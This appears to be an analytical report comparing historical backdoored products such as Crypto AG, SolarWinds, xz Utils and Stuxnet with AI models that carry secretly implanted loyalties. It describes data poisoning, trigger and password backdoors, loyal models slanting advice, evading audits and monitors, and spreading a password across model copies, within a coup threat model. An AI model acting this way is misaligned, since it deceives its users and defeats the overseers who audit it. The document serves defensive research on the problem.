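# Disanalogies between backdoored products and AI systems with implanted loyalties

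## Hidden access in a product and hidden loyalty in a model

A backdoored product is a device, technical standard or program that someone has altered so that an outsider can get in, or read the traffic passing through it, without the user's knowledge. Intelligence agencies have produced them for decades. The best-known case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned. An implanted loyalty, which researchers usually call a secret loyalty, is a newer idea. It is a disposition that someone deliberately trains into an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that the model advances one party's interests without disclosure. In both cases a customer relies on something that secretly serves a third party, so backdoored products look like a natural precedent for implanted loyalties. They differ in that an outsider has to use the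 access a backdoor provides, whereas a model with an implanted loyalty acts for the third party itself.

### What a backdoored product leaves to its operator

When an embassy clerk types a message into a cipher machine with a deliberately weakened cipher, the machine produces scrambled text that looks as strong as any other, and the clerk transmits it. The weakness has had no effect so far. To gain anything from it, an agency's staff must intercept the transmission and decrypt it using the shortcut that the weakness allows. Then someone has to read the message, decide whether it matters, and act on it.

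The agency in this example is the operator, the outside party who uses the hidden access. The machine provides the access, while people collect, decrypt, decide and act. A weakness like this gives passive access, which does nothing until an operator uses it. If the agency shuts its listening station, it learns nothing, even though the machine is still weak.

With software, the operator can often connect through the flaw and look around instead of waiting for traffic, but the work is still laborious. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, imagine Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 who have spent years planting flaws in thousands of codebases and searching for existing ones that vendors do not yet know about. The officers find the results impressive but inefficient, because each compromised system takes dedicated effort and defenders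 often patch the flaw before or soon after anyone uses it. The scenario is invented, but this part of it does not depend on future technology.

Some hostile software acts without an operator. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, did its damage this way, but its programmers had to work out the steps beforehand and write them into its code.

### How training puts behaviour into a model

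A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds to any input, rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. In the first stage, pre-training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After trillions of these small pieces of text, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people argue. In post-training, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and with ratings of its own answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

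The developer shapes a model's behaviour largely by choosing its training examples, and anyone else who can slip examples in can shape it too. Training examples planted to give a model hidden behaviour are called poisoned data. If enough of them pair a rare phrase with a certain response, the model learns the pairing the same way it learned grammar. Because the phrase hardly ever occurs elsewhere, the rest of the model's behaviour can stay much the same.

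Poisoning a model may take only a small number of documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They take this to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size. That is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not test models with more than 13 billion weights.

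Outsiders can try to implant a loyalty by posting text on the public internet in the hope that it ends up in a developer's pre-training data, but they cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether outsiders could ever produce anything as precise as a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning public data. They also worry about a cruder method, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate model's weights with the poisoned ones.

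### What counts as an implanted loyalty

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Operators here are the organisations that run the model for their own purposes. The paper calls the actor the principal, which could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. "Loyalty" refers to a pattern in what the model does, not to feelings.

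The definition excludes open loyalties, such as one that a developer announces by stating in its model spec (the document that describes how a model should behave) that the model puts the company's interests first. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with these. The definition also excludes a model with a general political slant, because it has no particular principal. Banerjee and Aarne treat this separately as systematic ideological bias, which evaluators can find fairly easily by asking many political questions.

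*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the Kwon paper by the research organisation Forethought, includes the condition that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. This condition matters for at least one real case. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, whose company xAI had built it. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If xAI was right, users had a model with an undisclosed tilt towards Musk that nobody had implanted. The word "implanted" excludes such accidents, which suits a comparison with deliberately rigged cipher machines.

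Kwon and colleagues sort the loyalties that meet the definition along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations that activate the loyalty. At the narrow end, a trigger (an input chosen by the attacker) switches on the hidden behaviour. At the broad end, the model itself continually assesses whether the moment is suitable. Action breadth is how far the model chooses what to do, from one act fixed in advance to whatever it judges will serve the principal.

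| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | A military drone works normally until it detects a certain visual marker, then fails to engage the target | An office assistant works normally until a code phrase turns up in a file, then looks for any way to help the principal |
| **Broad activation** | A coding agent assesses every job for its value to the principal and, where the job is suitable, always plants the same flaw | A policy adviser looks for openings in every conversation and picks a different way to exploit each one |

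The drone is an example from Banerjee and Aarne; the other three are illustrations. Many plausible cases fall between the corners. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines a model that is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges the user towards Pyongyang's framing when the conversation touches on Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions. He calls this a narrow loyalty, but it needs no password and the model would have to compose each nudge afresh, so it falls between the extremes on both dimensions.

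Most of the experimental work has studied narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with secret loyalties made for study, at three sizes. Whether current methods could produce a broad loyalty is still an open question. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that the answer depends more on the model than on the attacker. In their view, the same poisoning technique that gives today's model a simple bias could give a more capable one the ability to plan, adapt and avoid detection on the attacker's behalf. The hidden weakness in a cipher machine does not gain abilities like these when the manufacturer releases a better machine.

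### Two things called a backdoor

The word "backdoor" is confusing here because security engineers and machine learning researchers use it differently. In security engineering, a backdoor is a hidden way into a product, which somebody must then use. In machine learning, the word usually means a trigger backdoor, where a model has been trained to respond to a fixed trigger with a fixed behaviour, both chosen by the attacker.

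Banerjee and Aarne use both senses in their 2028 scenario, which also shows how one can lead to the other. The Chinese officers stop planting flaws by hand and instead poison an AI coding agent, which then writes subtle bugs whenever it detects signs of an American software environment. This conditional behavior is a trigger backdoor. The bugs are backdoors in the engineer's sense, because they sit in banks' and contractors' software and give passive access that the officers still have to exploit. The attack on one model therefore produces a very large number of backdoored products.

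A trigger backdoor that secretly serves an identifiable party also counts as a loyalty, and belongs in the top left corner of the table. But a trigger backdoor need not serve anyone in particular. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which let users get past the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne reasonably count this as a backdoor, but the model did not go on to advance any principal's interests.

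The ambiguity of "backdoor" matters because AI researchers who ask how secret loyalties differ from backdoors generally mean trigger backdoors. They point out, for instance, that a broad loyalty has no fixed trigger for a defender to search for, and that instilling one probably takes more poisoned data. Both points may be right, but they don't apply to a cipher machine, which has no learned trigger or training data. Even if loyalties were proven harder to find than trigger backdoors, they might not be harder to find than a weakened cipher.

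Banerjee's argument that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment (unwanted goals that emerge from training by accident) could lead readers to a similar mistake. One of his reasons is that the list of possible principals is short, so auditors can test for loyalty to each. He estimates about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if one adds all the technical insiders at AI companies. The short list is a real advantage over defending against accidental goals, which could be almost anything. But the list of agencies with the means and motive to rig a cipher machine was also short, so in this respect a model's defenders are no better off than the machine's customers were.

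### Why the comparison matters

Much of the concern about secret loyalties comes from an argument about coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state, including an established democracy. It names three risk factors: AI workforces that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

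Their argument about secret loyalties starts from the fact that a coup has always needed soldiers, who can refuse. Autonomous weapons that appear to obey the law but in fact serve one person would remove that obstacle. An army would test such weapons before buying them, but in their account the tampering might have happened long before. The head of an AI company could have the company's internal systems make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation could do the same to its successor, and a descendant might eventually end up in military hardware. By then the systems could be trying hard to pass the army's tests.

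This argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and is widely deployed in governments and armed forces. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would then be very difficult because of the technical work involved. They considered the deceptive behaviour that people had trained into models basic and easy to discover. That last judgement is now somewhat dated, because Lamerton and Roger report low detection rates in black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, even after they told the auditors who the principal was.

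The coup report compares an AI system with a hidden loyalty to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. This comparison fits the part of the problem that involves judgement. It fits manufacturing less well, because a spy is one person, while a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. The backdoored product is a closer precedent for tampering that happens at the source and then spreads through ordinary sales.

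### Concealment time, reach and exposure routes

Three questions about that precedent are also relevant to models: how long the compromise stayed hidden, how far it reached, and how it was exposed. Concealment time runs from the start of a compromise to a stated stage of exposure, which may be suspicion, technical confirmation or proof of who was responsible. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, researchers at the AI company reach technical confirmation when they discover the tampering about nine months after the coding agent's release. The concealment time is longer than nine months because it starts with the poisoned training run, and proving that Chinese intelligence was responsible might take longer still.

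The reach of a compromise is the number of users it affects and what it can do to each of them. In the scenario, the compromise affects millions of software engineers and gives the attackers administrative access to financial and military systems. An exposure route is the way a compromise becomes known. In this case the developer found it through technical analysis, but an insider, a leak or some visible consequence might have revealed it first.

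The differences between products and models can help or hinder whoever implants a loyalty. A model that acts on its loyalty by itself needs no intercept station or codebreakers, so fewer people might reveal the secret. But the model has to act, often in front of its users, whereas an agency that only listens leaves nothing for the victim to notice. Banerjee adds that developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it any private channel, neither of which is possible with a human sleeper agent, although he expects both measures to weaken as models become more capable. A single widely used model could carry one loyalty into thousands of institutions, but a principal is unlikely to have compromised every AI company at once, so a suspicious government could give several companies' models the same problem and look for the one whose answers diverge. Banerjee likes this defence but doubts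 that it will last, because he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull so far ahead that no comparable model remains.

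## How long compromised products stayed hidden, how far they spread and how they were exposed

Crypto AG is the best documented case of a compromised commercial product, largely because a secret CIA history of the operation reached the press. The story starts about twenty years before any intelligence agency owned the company.

### The understanding between Hagelin and Friedman

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, became rich during the Second World War by selling the US Army the rights to a portable cipher machine. After the war most countries used Hagelin equipment, and American codebreakers could read the messages it encrypted. His next model, the CX-52, threatened to end this, because its wheels advanced in an irregular pattern that defeated the existing methods of attack. William Friedman, a leading American cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's, warned that the codebreakers would be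 unable to read these countries' messages within a few years.

In January 1950 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only machines that the Americans could break and let the CIA control sales of the secure ones. In return, Hagelin would receive $700,000 and help in moving his family to the United States. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the committee responsible for American codebreaking rejected the deal because it did not trust Hagelin, and a revised proposal failed in June 1951. Hagelin went home and cooperated without an agreement. He told the Americans who his customers were, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

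Accounts differ on when the two sides agreed. Press reports point to a 1951 meeting at a Washington club. The National Security Archive (2020), a Washington nonprofit that works to get government records declassified, gives more weight to February 1955, when Friedman brought an officially authorised proposal to Hagelin's factory in Zug and Hagelin promptly accepted it. The Archive believes this was the first agreement to limit the strength of machines sold to certain customers.

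Rigged instruction manuals were probably one way of weakening customers' security. Even a theoretically sound Hagelin machine could be easy to break if its user set it up badly, so whoever wrote the instructions had some control over how secure the customer's messages were. Friedman's letters show that he prepared a CX-52 booklet himself instead of leaving it to Crypto AG's staff. In 1957 he reported plans for a new line of machines with several levels of security. Countries oriented to the West would get the strongest, friendly neutrals such as Finland would get something weaker, and countries of "doubtful orientation", including India, Indonesia and Egypt, would get the weakest. Secret printed marks would distinguish the sets of instructions. The Archive considers the rigged manuals a theory supported by the documents, and says that nobody knows exactly how the CX-52 was limited.

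Hagelin also broke the arrangement in 1957, when he covertly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the American denial list. He resented losing sales to Siemens, and unsold machines were piling up.

### What the CIA and BND bought

The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company in June 1970, each taking half the shares. They signed their secret agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). They paid $5.75 million, according to Greg Miller's *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (2020), the Washington Post's account of its joint investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television. Hagelin had already set up a Liechtenstein structure that concealed who held the shares. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, notes that only a select few of the company's own employees knew about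 the new ownership. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, and Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994.

By then Crypto AG was selling electronic machines, and the weakness was in the cipher instead of the manual. Miller reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, shaped the algorithms so that its analysts could break a message much faster than the customer would expect, in some cases in seconds instead of months, but did not make the machines leak their keys. The machines therefore gave the NSA only passive access for as long as the operation lasted.

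Counts of Crypto AG's customers vary. Miller gives more than 120 countries from the 1950s into the 2000s, Kornbluh (2020) more than 100, and Dobson and colleagues over sixty. These are counts of buyers, some of whom received uncompromised equipment. The Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices they bought and even influence the design, apparently never got a weak one.

Miller writes that in the 1980s Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. Crypto's customers included the South American military regimes behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents. The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) documents that these regimes used the devices without realising who owned the company.

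The Soviet Union and China, the two governments whose messages Washington most wanted to read, were not Crypto AG customers. They relied on their own cryptographic technology, according to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020). The operation spread very widely, but it did not reach states with the skill to do without a foreign supplier.

### How Crypto AG's secret came out

GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the inquiry by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, reports that the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the firm. He also said that it built weaknesses into devices for export on their orders. He was very probably Peter Frutiger, an engineer. In Miller's account, the company fired Frutiger that year after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's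 diplomatic traffic. Frutiger had apparently fixed the flaws in Syria's machines without asking anyone.

The police took the allegation to the army's signals office, which in April 1979 recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it. Getting one from a neighbouring country took until 1982. The office was competent and knew what it was looking for, but a year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor finally refute the charge. It had found a discrepancy between the machine's logic circuits and the user documentation, which left manipulation possible.

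Other engineers at Crypto AG found weaknesses in its products without learning who had ordered them or why. Miller reports that Mengia Caflisch, hired in 1978, soon began testing the products with a colleague. They found that they could break one of the machines if they had about 100 characters of a message in both plain and enciphered form. Caflisch then designed a much stronger algorithm, and the factory made 50 machines with it before managers who knew the secret stopped production.

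During the Falklands War of 1982, a British member of parliament said publicly that Britain had been reading Argentina's telegrams for years. Argentina suspected its Crypto machines, and the company sent a mathematician, who was working for the CIA, to Buenos Aires. According to Miller, he blamed an outdated speech scrambler and vouched for the main product, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

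In April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed American soldiers. When President Reagan announced air strikes on Libya, he described messages that Tripoli had exchanged with its mission in East Berlin before and after the attack. Libya used Crypto AG's machines, and a careful listener could infer that the Americans had read the traffic. Iran, another customer, grew suspicious but did not act for six years.

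In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and accused him of spying. He knew nothing about the operation. Iran held him for nine months and released him after the company paid about $1 million, which Miller says the BND supplied. Crypto AG dismissed him in the spring of 1993, and the Swiss press took up his story. The federal police questioned him again in 1994, along with 20 current and former employees and board members. Only two of the 20 could describe alleged manipulation of devices, and the rest had heard rumours. The police dropped the matter without establishing who owned the company.

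Another part of the same government, the Swiss foreign intelligence service, already had reliable information about the ownership and the weak ciphers from the autumn of 1993. It began collecting technical details so that it could break the machines itself, and kept this from the minister responsible and from parliament. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English digest of the committee's findings, adds that only the head of the service, his successors and at most two other employees knew. The digest also describes the Maximator alliance, in which Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had cooperated since 1976 and shared the algorithms of the weakened machines. By the 1990s, several states could exploit Crypto AG's weakness while dozens of others still trusted the product.

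In 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a long investigation that tied the NSA to the design of Crypto AG's machines. Miller reports that about half a dozen customers cancelled or suspended their contracts amid the publicity. Iran, which had jailed Bühler, resumed buying almost at once. Suspicion alone did little to protect customers, because a government that stopped buying from Crypto AG had to find another supplier it could trust or learn to make ciphers itself.

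The next evidence came from documents. James Bamford had found Friedman's papers in a library while researching his 1982 book on the NSA, and the US government then reclassified some of them. The NSA released a large part of the collection, heavily redacted, in 2015 (Crypto Museum says 2014). The papers confirmed an understanding in the 1950s but not the 1970 purchase, because Friedman had left the business by then. Miller and his partners published proof of the purchase in February 2020, drawing on the CIA's own history and a parallel German account. The Swiss committee obtained the CIA history and found no reason to doubt that it was authentic. It also traced the leaked version to a copy that the German side had received around 2005 and annotated.

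Counting from June 1970, Crypto AG's compromise stayed hidden for seven years if the 1977 complaint marks the end of concealment, about 16 if Reagan's remarks do, 22 if Bühler's arrest does, and 50 if the end is public proof of who was responsible. The 1977 complaint named the right culprits but reached nobody who would act on it. The public proof came too late to protect anyone, since the CIA had sold off the company's assets in 2018.

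### Juniper, SolarWinds, xz Utils and the pagers

More recent compromises have mostly involved software, and most came to light much faster. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. One piece was a master password that let an intruder log in as an administrator. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on the private connections that the firewalls protected. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) traced the second piece to a 2012 version of the software. Juniper had been using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that cryptographers already suspected of containing an NSA backdoor, and the intruder had replaced one of its constants.

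The decryption flaw went unnoticed for a little over three years. Juniper did not say how many customers it had harmed. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper's investigators had linked the intrusion to Chinese state hackers, but the company did not confirm this. The identification of the operator therefore rests on press reporting, although the technical proof is solid.

Intruders compromised the system that assembled Orion, a program for managing computer networks made by the Texan company SolarWinds. They got in by September 2019, and from March 2020 the company's official updates carried their code. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The code contacted the intruders' servers, and the intruders chose which customers to pursue further. By the White House's count, they chose about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

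The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, found the code in December 2020. It had started investigating because someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The compromise had stayed hidden for about fifteen months after the break-in and nine after the first tainted update. The United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a trial Orion server in May 2020 and called in outside experts, who did not identify the cause. The Swiss test of a cipher machine had also followed early suspicion and missed the hidden part.

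Xz Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, and one overworked volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first patch in October 2021, made useful contributions for two years and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers through their remote login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release.

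The backdoor had reached test and frequently updated versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that companies run, so it reached almost none of the huge number of machines it could have. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Israeli intelligence put explosives in the batteries of pagers and walkie-talkies and sold the devices to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, through companies that looked independent. The Washington Post reported that rigged walkie-talkies had been in Lebanon since 2015, and that for nine years Israel had used them only to listen. Hezbollah bought about 5,000 of the pagers and was handing them out by early 2024. On 17 September 2024 thousands of the pagers exploded, and Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed at least 37 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000.

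Hezbollah inspected its equipment, and some press reports say a few members had become suspicious just before the attack. But the compromise came to light because the operator decided to use it. Israel's prime minister acknowledged the operation that November.

### The cases side by side

The table also includes the ANOM phones, which the FBI secretly ran and criminals bought for private messaging. "Start" gives the earliest date the record supports and, where it differs, the date customers first received the altered product.

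| Case | Start | First suspicion | Proof | Reach | Exposure route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1950s understanding; purchase in June 1970 | 1977 (insider); 1982–1992 (customers) | February 2020 | Over 120 customer countries by the highest count, not all with weak machines | Insiders, a president's remarks and an arrest; finally a leak |
| Juniper firewalls | 2012 | Late 2015 | December 2015 for the code; operator unconfirmed | Unknown number of firewall owners | Internal code review |
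| SolarWinds Orion | September 2019; updates from March 2020 | May 2020 | December 2020 for the code; April 2021 for Russia's role | Under 18,000 customers; about 100 companies and nine agencies pursued further | Technical analysis by a victim |
| xz Utils | October 2021; backdoor in February 2024 | March 2024 | March 2024 for the code; operator unknown | Mostly test versions of Linux; no known victims | Engineer investigating slow logins |
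| Hezbollah's radios and pagers | 2015 (radios); early 2024 (pagers) | Reportedly days before the attack | September 2024; Israeli acknowledgement in November | About 5,000 pagers, plus radios; at least 37 dead | Detonation by the operator |
| ANOM phones | 2018 | March 2021 (anonymous blog post) | June 2021 | About 12,000 phones in over 100 countries | Announcement by the police |

Technical analysis exposed all three software compromises but played no comparable role in exposing Crypto AG. Access explains part of the difference. Freund could measure the suspect program on his own machine, whereas the Swiss signals office waited three years for a cipher machine to examine. Luck also mattered, since neither Freund nor FireEye set out to find a planted flaw in a supplier's product. If the xz backdoor had run half a second faster, it might well have reached the stable versions of Linux.

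How widely a compromised product spreads has no simple relationship to how long it stays hidden. The SolarWinds compromise put code into thousands of networks and stayed hidden for months. The pagers went to one organisation, and the operator itself ended the secrecy. How the operator uses the access seems to matter more. Reagan, for example, alarmed some of Crypto AG's customers by using the intelligence publicly in a speech.

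### The compromises that nobody has counted

The table includes only compromises that were exposed, so it omits any that are still secret or that ended without anyone finding out. If such cases are common, the typical concealment time is longer than the table suggests. Fame also distorts the sample, probably in more than one direction. Writers often discuss Crypto AG because it lasted so long and xz Utils because it nearly went unnoticed before one man caught it, but they give less attention to dull compromises of middling length.

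There is direct evidence that more products were compromised than the known cases. According to a 2007 briefing paper cited by the Swiss committee, many makers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for some of their customers, at the instigation of the United States and some of its allies. One such maker was discovered almost by accident, and might never have been exposed without the scandal over Crypto AG. The committee's investigators found handwritten notes by a former defence minister, which showed that between 2002 and 2008 the government had learned that a Swiss firm other than Crypto AG had sold it insecure equipment. The government fixed the weakness but did not disclose it publicly. In November 2020, Swiss television identified the firm as Omnisec and reported that the bank UBS was among the other buyers.

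Records also disappear. The Swiss intelligence service destroyed correspondence with foreign partner services between 2011 and 2014, and the committee called it a stroke of luck that the important Crypto AG files had survived in a former command bunker.

Start dates also distort the comparison. A compromise that began in 2020 can be in the table in 2026 only if someone exposed it within about six years, whereas one that began in 1970 could have stayed hidden for more than 50. The software cases in the table are recent, so they were bound to look short-lived beside Crypto AG. They may also be easier to detect, and there are good reasons to think so, but the gap between 34 days and 50 years is not a fair measure of how much easier.

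Another problem is that the operators of the pagers and the ANOM phones chose when to end the operations. The walkie-talkies went undetected for nine years, so the concealment could last at least that long, but this doesn't show how much longer they would have gone unnoticed if Israel had kept listening.

### A broader sample from RAND

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, examined zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor, and the exploits that take advantage of them. A private research group that developed exploits gave them data on more than 200, covering 2002 to 2016. Many were still secret when the study ended, whereas historians of espionage lack a sample that includes unexposed secrets.

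This allowed them to use survival analysis, the method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. If an exploit was four years old and still secret, its final lifetime was unknown but at least four years, and the calculation used that minimum. Leaving out the exploits that were still secret would have biased the estimated lifetime downwards, as averaging only over exposed spying operations does.

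The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from the group's initial discovery of the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws. Ablon and Bogart looked for features, such as the type of software, that would predict a long or short life, but found none that clearly did.

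A flaw in widely used software can easily survive for years, even when vendors and independent researchers are searching the code. The three years that the Juniper backdoor stayed hidden therefore seem unremarkable, and the quick discovery of the xz backdoor seems lucky.

The figure needs careful interpretation because the vast majority of these flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. It measures the time from when the group found a flaw, which may have been in the code for years before that, to when the flaw became public. A flaw could become public without anyone learning that somebody had been exploiting it, so nothing in the study corresponds to proving who was responsible. The data also came from a single group, whose choice of targets may not be typical.

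Above all, nobody planted an accidental bug, so no engineer can report the plot to the police and no agency writes a history of it that might leak. The 6.9-year figure therefore comes closest to measuring how long flaws that look like honest mistakes last before someone finds them by technical means. A well-disguised planted flaw might survive that kind of search for longer, but insiders or leaks could also expose it, and RAND's data don't measure that risk.

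## Who decides to act: an outside operator or the model

Egypt was a Crypto AG customer when it negotiated a peace accord with Israel and the United States at Camp David in September 1978. Miller reports that the NSA was monitoring President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo. The weak cipher let the NSA read the messages, but people still had to decide what to do with them.

### An operator with a weakened cipher machine

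Once an agency has intercepted and decrypted a message like one of Sadat's, a linguist translates it, and an analyst selects it from the day's messages because it bears on a point the negotiators are disputing. If it shows that Egypt would settle for less than it is demanding, the agency has to weigh the value of passing this on against the risk of revealing the source. If an American negotiator pushes exactly where Egypt is ready to give way, the Egyptians may wonder how he knew. To avoid this, he could wait until they hint at their position, or the agency could withhold the message from him.

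The agency can also keep reading messages without acting on them. This is often sensible, because using what it learns can raise suspicion, as happened in Iran after Reagan's remarks about Libya.

### A model with a broad loyalty

Now suppose that a delegation brings an AI policy adviser to the talks, and that the adviser has a broad loyalty to a rival government. An aide asks it to compare three positions on a border crossing. The model has to recognise that the rival government has a stake in the answer and work out which position that government would prefer. It also has to estimate whether the aide or an automated monitor would notice a slanted comparison, and whether the request might be a test. Then it can leave out an awkward precedent, exaggerate the drawbacks of one option, or answer honestly and wait for a better chance. The model does all of this within one response and may do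 it again at the next request.

A model with an implanted loyalty does much of the work that a backdoored product leaves to its outside operator. A spy agency pays for its own listening stations and linguists, but a loyal model does the equivalent work on its victim's computers and at its victim's expense. That work includes hiding the compromise. When Argentina became suspicious of its Crypto machines, the company had to send a mathematician to Buenos Aires to reassure it. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an online essay, lists the abilities a model might need to avoid detection by itself, such as behaving convincingly during security audits and forging a software project's change history.

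The principal also loses control over whether and when to act, and may not like that. An intelligence chief can forbid any use of a source during a delicate week. The model has only its training and current input to go on, so it may act during that week anyway, and the principal may never learn that it did. The Americans at least learned what Sadat had written when they read his messages, whereas a principal who sees the other side drop a demand can't easily tell whether the model contributed. Stopping is also harder, because an agency can abandon an operation by no longer listening, while a principal with second thoughts has to change the behaviour of a model already in use in many offices.

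Even an openly loyal agent has to make difficult judgements. *Loyal Agents* (2026) is about training AI agents to protect the party they represent when the other side holds different information. Whether it is safe to disclose a fact depends on what the opponent can infer from it and do with it, so the agent has to judge whose interests it represents and who is authorized to see what. The paper treats each disclosure as irreversible. A secretly loyal agent has to make the same judgements while also keeping its user from working out whom it really serves.

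### Passwords divide the work

A password can leave some of these decisions with a person. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, distinguishes three attacks by whether there is a password and what it does. A model with a non-password loyalty pursues its hidden goal all the time. A model with a password-triggered loyalty behaves normally until it sees the password, then pursues the goal using its own judgement. In the third attack, the password only removes the model's safety guardrails, so the model carries out whatever instructions come next.

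This last version closely resembles the cipher machine. It gives passive access to a very capable assistant, but someone still has to supply the password and a plan. Forethought considers it much less worrying than the two loyalties, though possibly much harder to defend against.

If a password triggers the loyalty, a person can choose when to activate it and leave the rest to the models. In Forethought's example, an insider at an AI company puts the password into the company's code or into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The copies of the model that see the password pass it on to other copies they deal with, until most copies are pursuing the hidden goal.

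Using a password also means that someone has to deliver it, which a loyal model might have made unnecessary. In one variation on their 2028 scenario, Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding agent that plants bugs only when it sees a secret passphrase. Chinese intelligence can use this version because, in the scenario, it has insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies who can put the passphrase in the right files. Another version needs no insiders, because the agent acts only when it finds two things together, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. But the attackers have to choose their targets before training and can't change them afterwards.

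| Compromise | Who picks the moment | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened cipher machine | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Password that removes guardrails | Operator | Operator | Model |
| Password-triggered loyalty | Operator at first, then the model | Model | Model |
| Stuxnet | Programmers, through conditions set in advance | Programmers, in advance | Malware |
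| Broad loyalty | Model | Model | Model |

### Stuxnet acted without live control

Malware such as Stuxnet can also act without an outside operator, so this ability alone does not distinguish AI models from backdoored products. Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers were not connected to the internet. The security firm Symantec analyzed the malware and concluded that its makers had therefore built everything it needed for the sabotage into the program.

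Stuxnet could carry out its attack without anyone giving it an order. It spread through USB sticks and local networks, looking for Siemens industrial controllers connected to particular makes of frequency converter, the devices that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. When it found them, it monitored normal operation for about two weeks. It then raised the frequency from roughly 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for fifteen minutes and restored it. About 27 days later it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for fifty minutes. It also hid its changes to the controllers' code from the plant's engineers.

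A conventional program can find its target, wait, act and conceal what it has done, as Stuxnet did. But Stuxnet's programmers had settled each step beforehand, which required detailed knowledge of the plant. If Iran had switched to another make of converter, the sabotage code would have stayed idle, because the program could not look for another way to damage a centrifuge. It also could not decide that it had spread far enough. It infected around 100,000 computers, most of them of no use to its makers. A small Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran whose computer kept restarting.

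Stuxnet resembles a trigger backdoor with an unusually elaborate trigger. A broad loyalty differs from it because it leaves some choices for the model to make when a situation arises. This difference would remain even if both ran for years without outside communication.

### The loyal model may still need to hear from its principal

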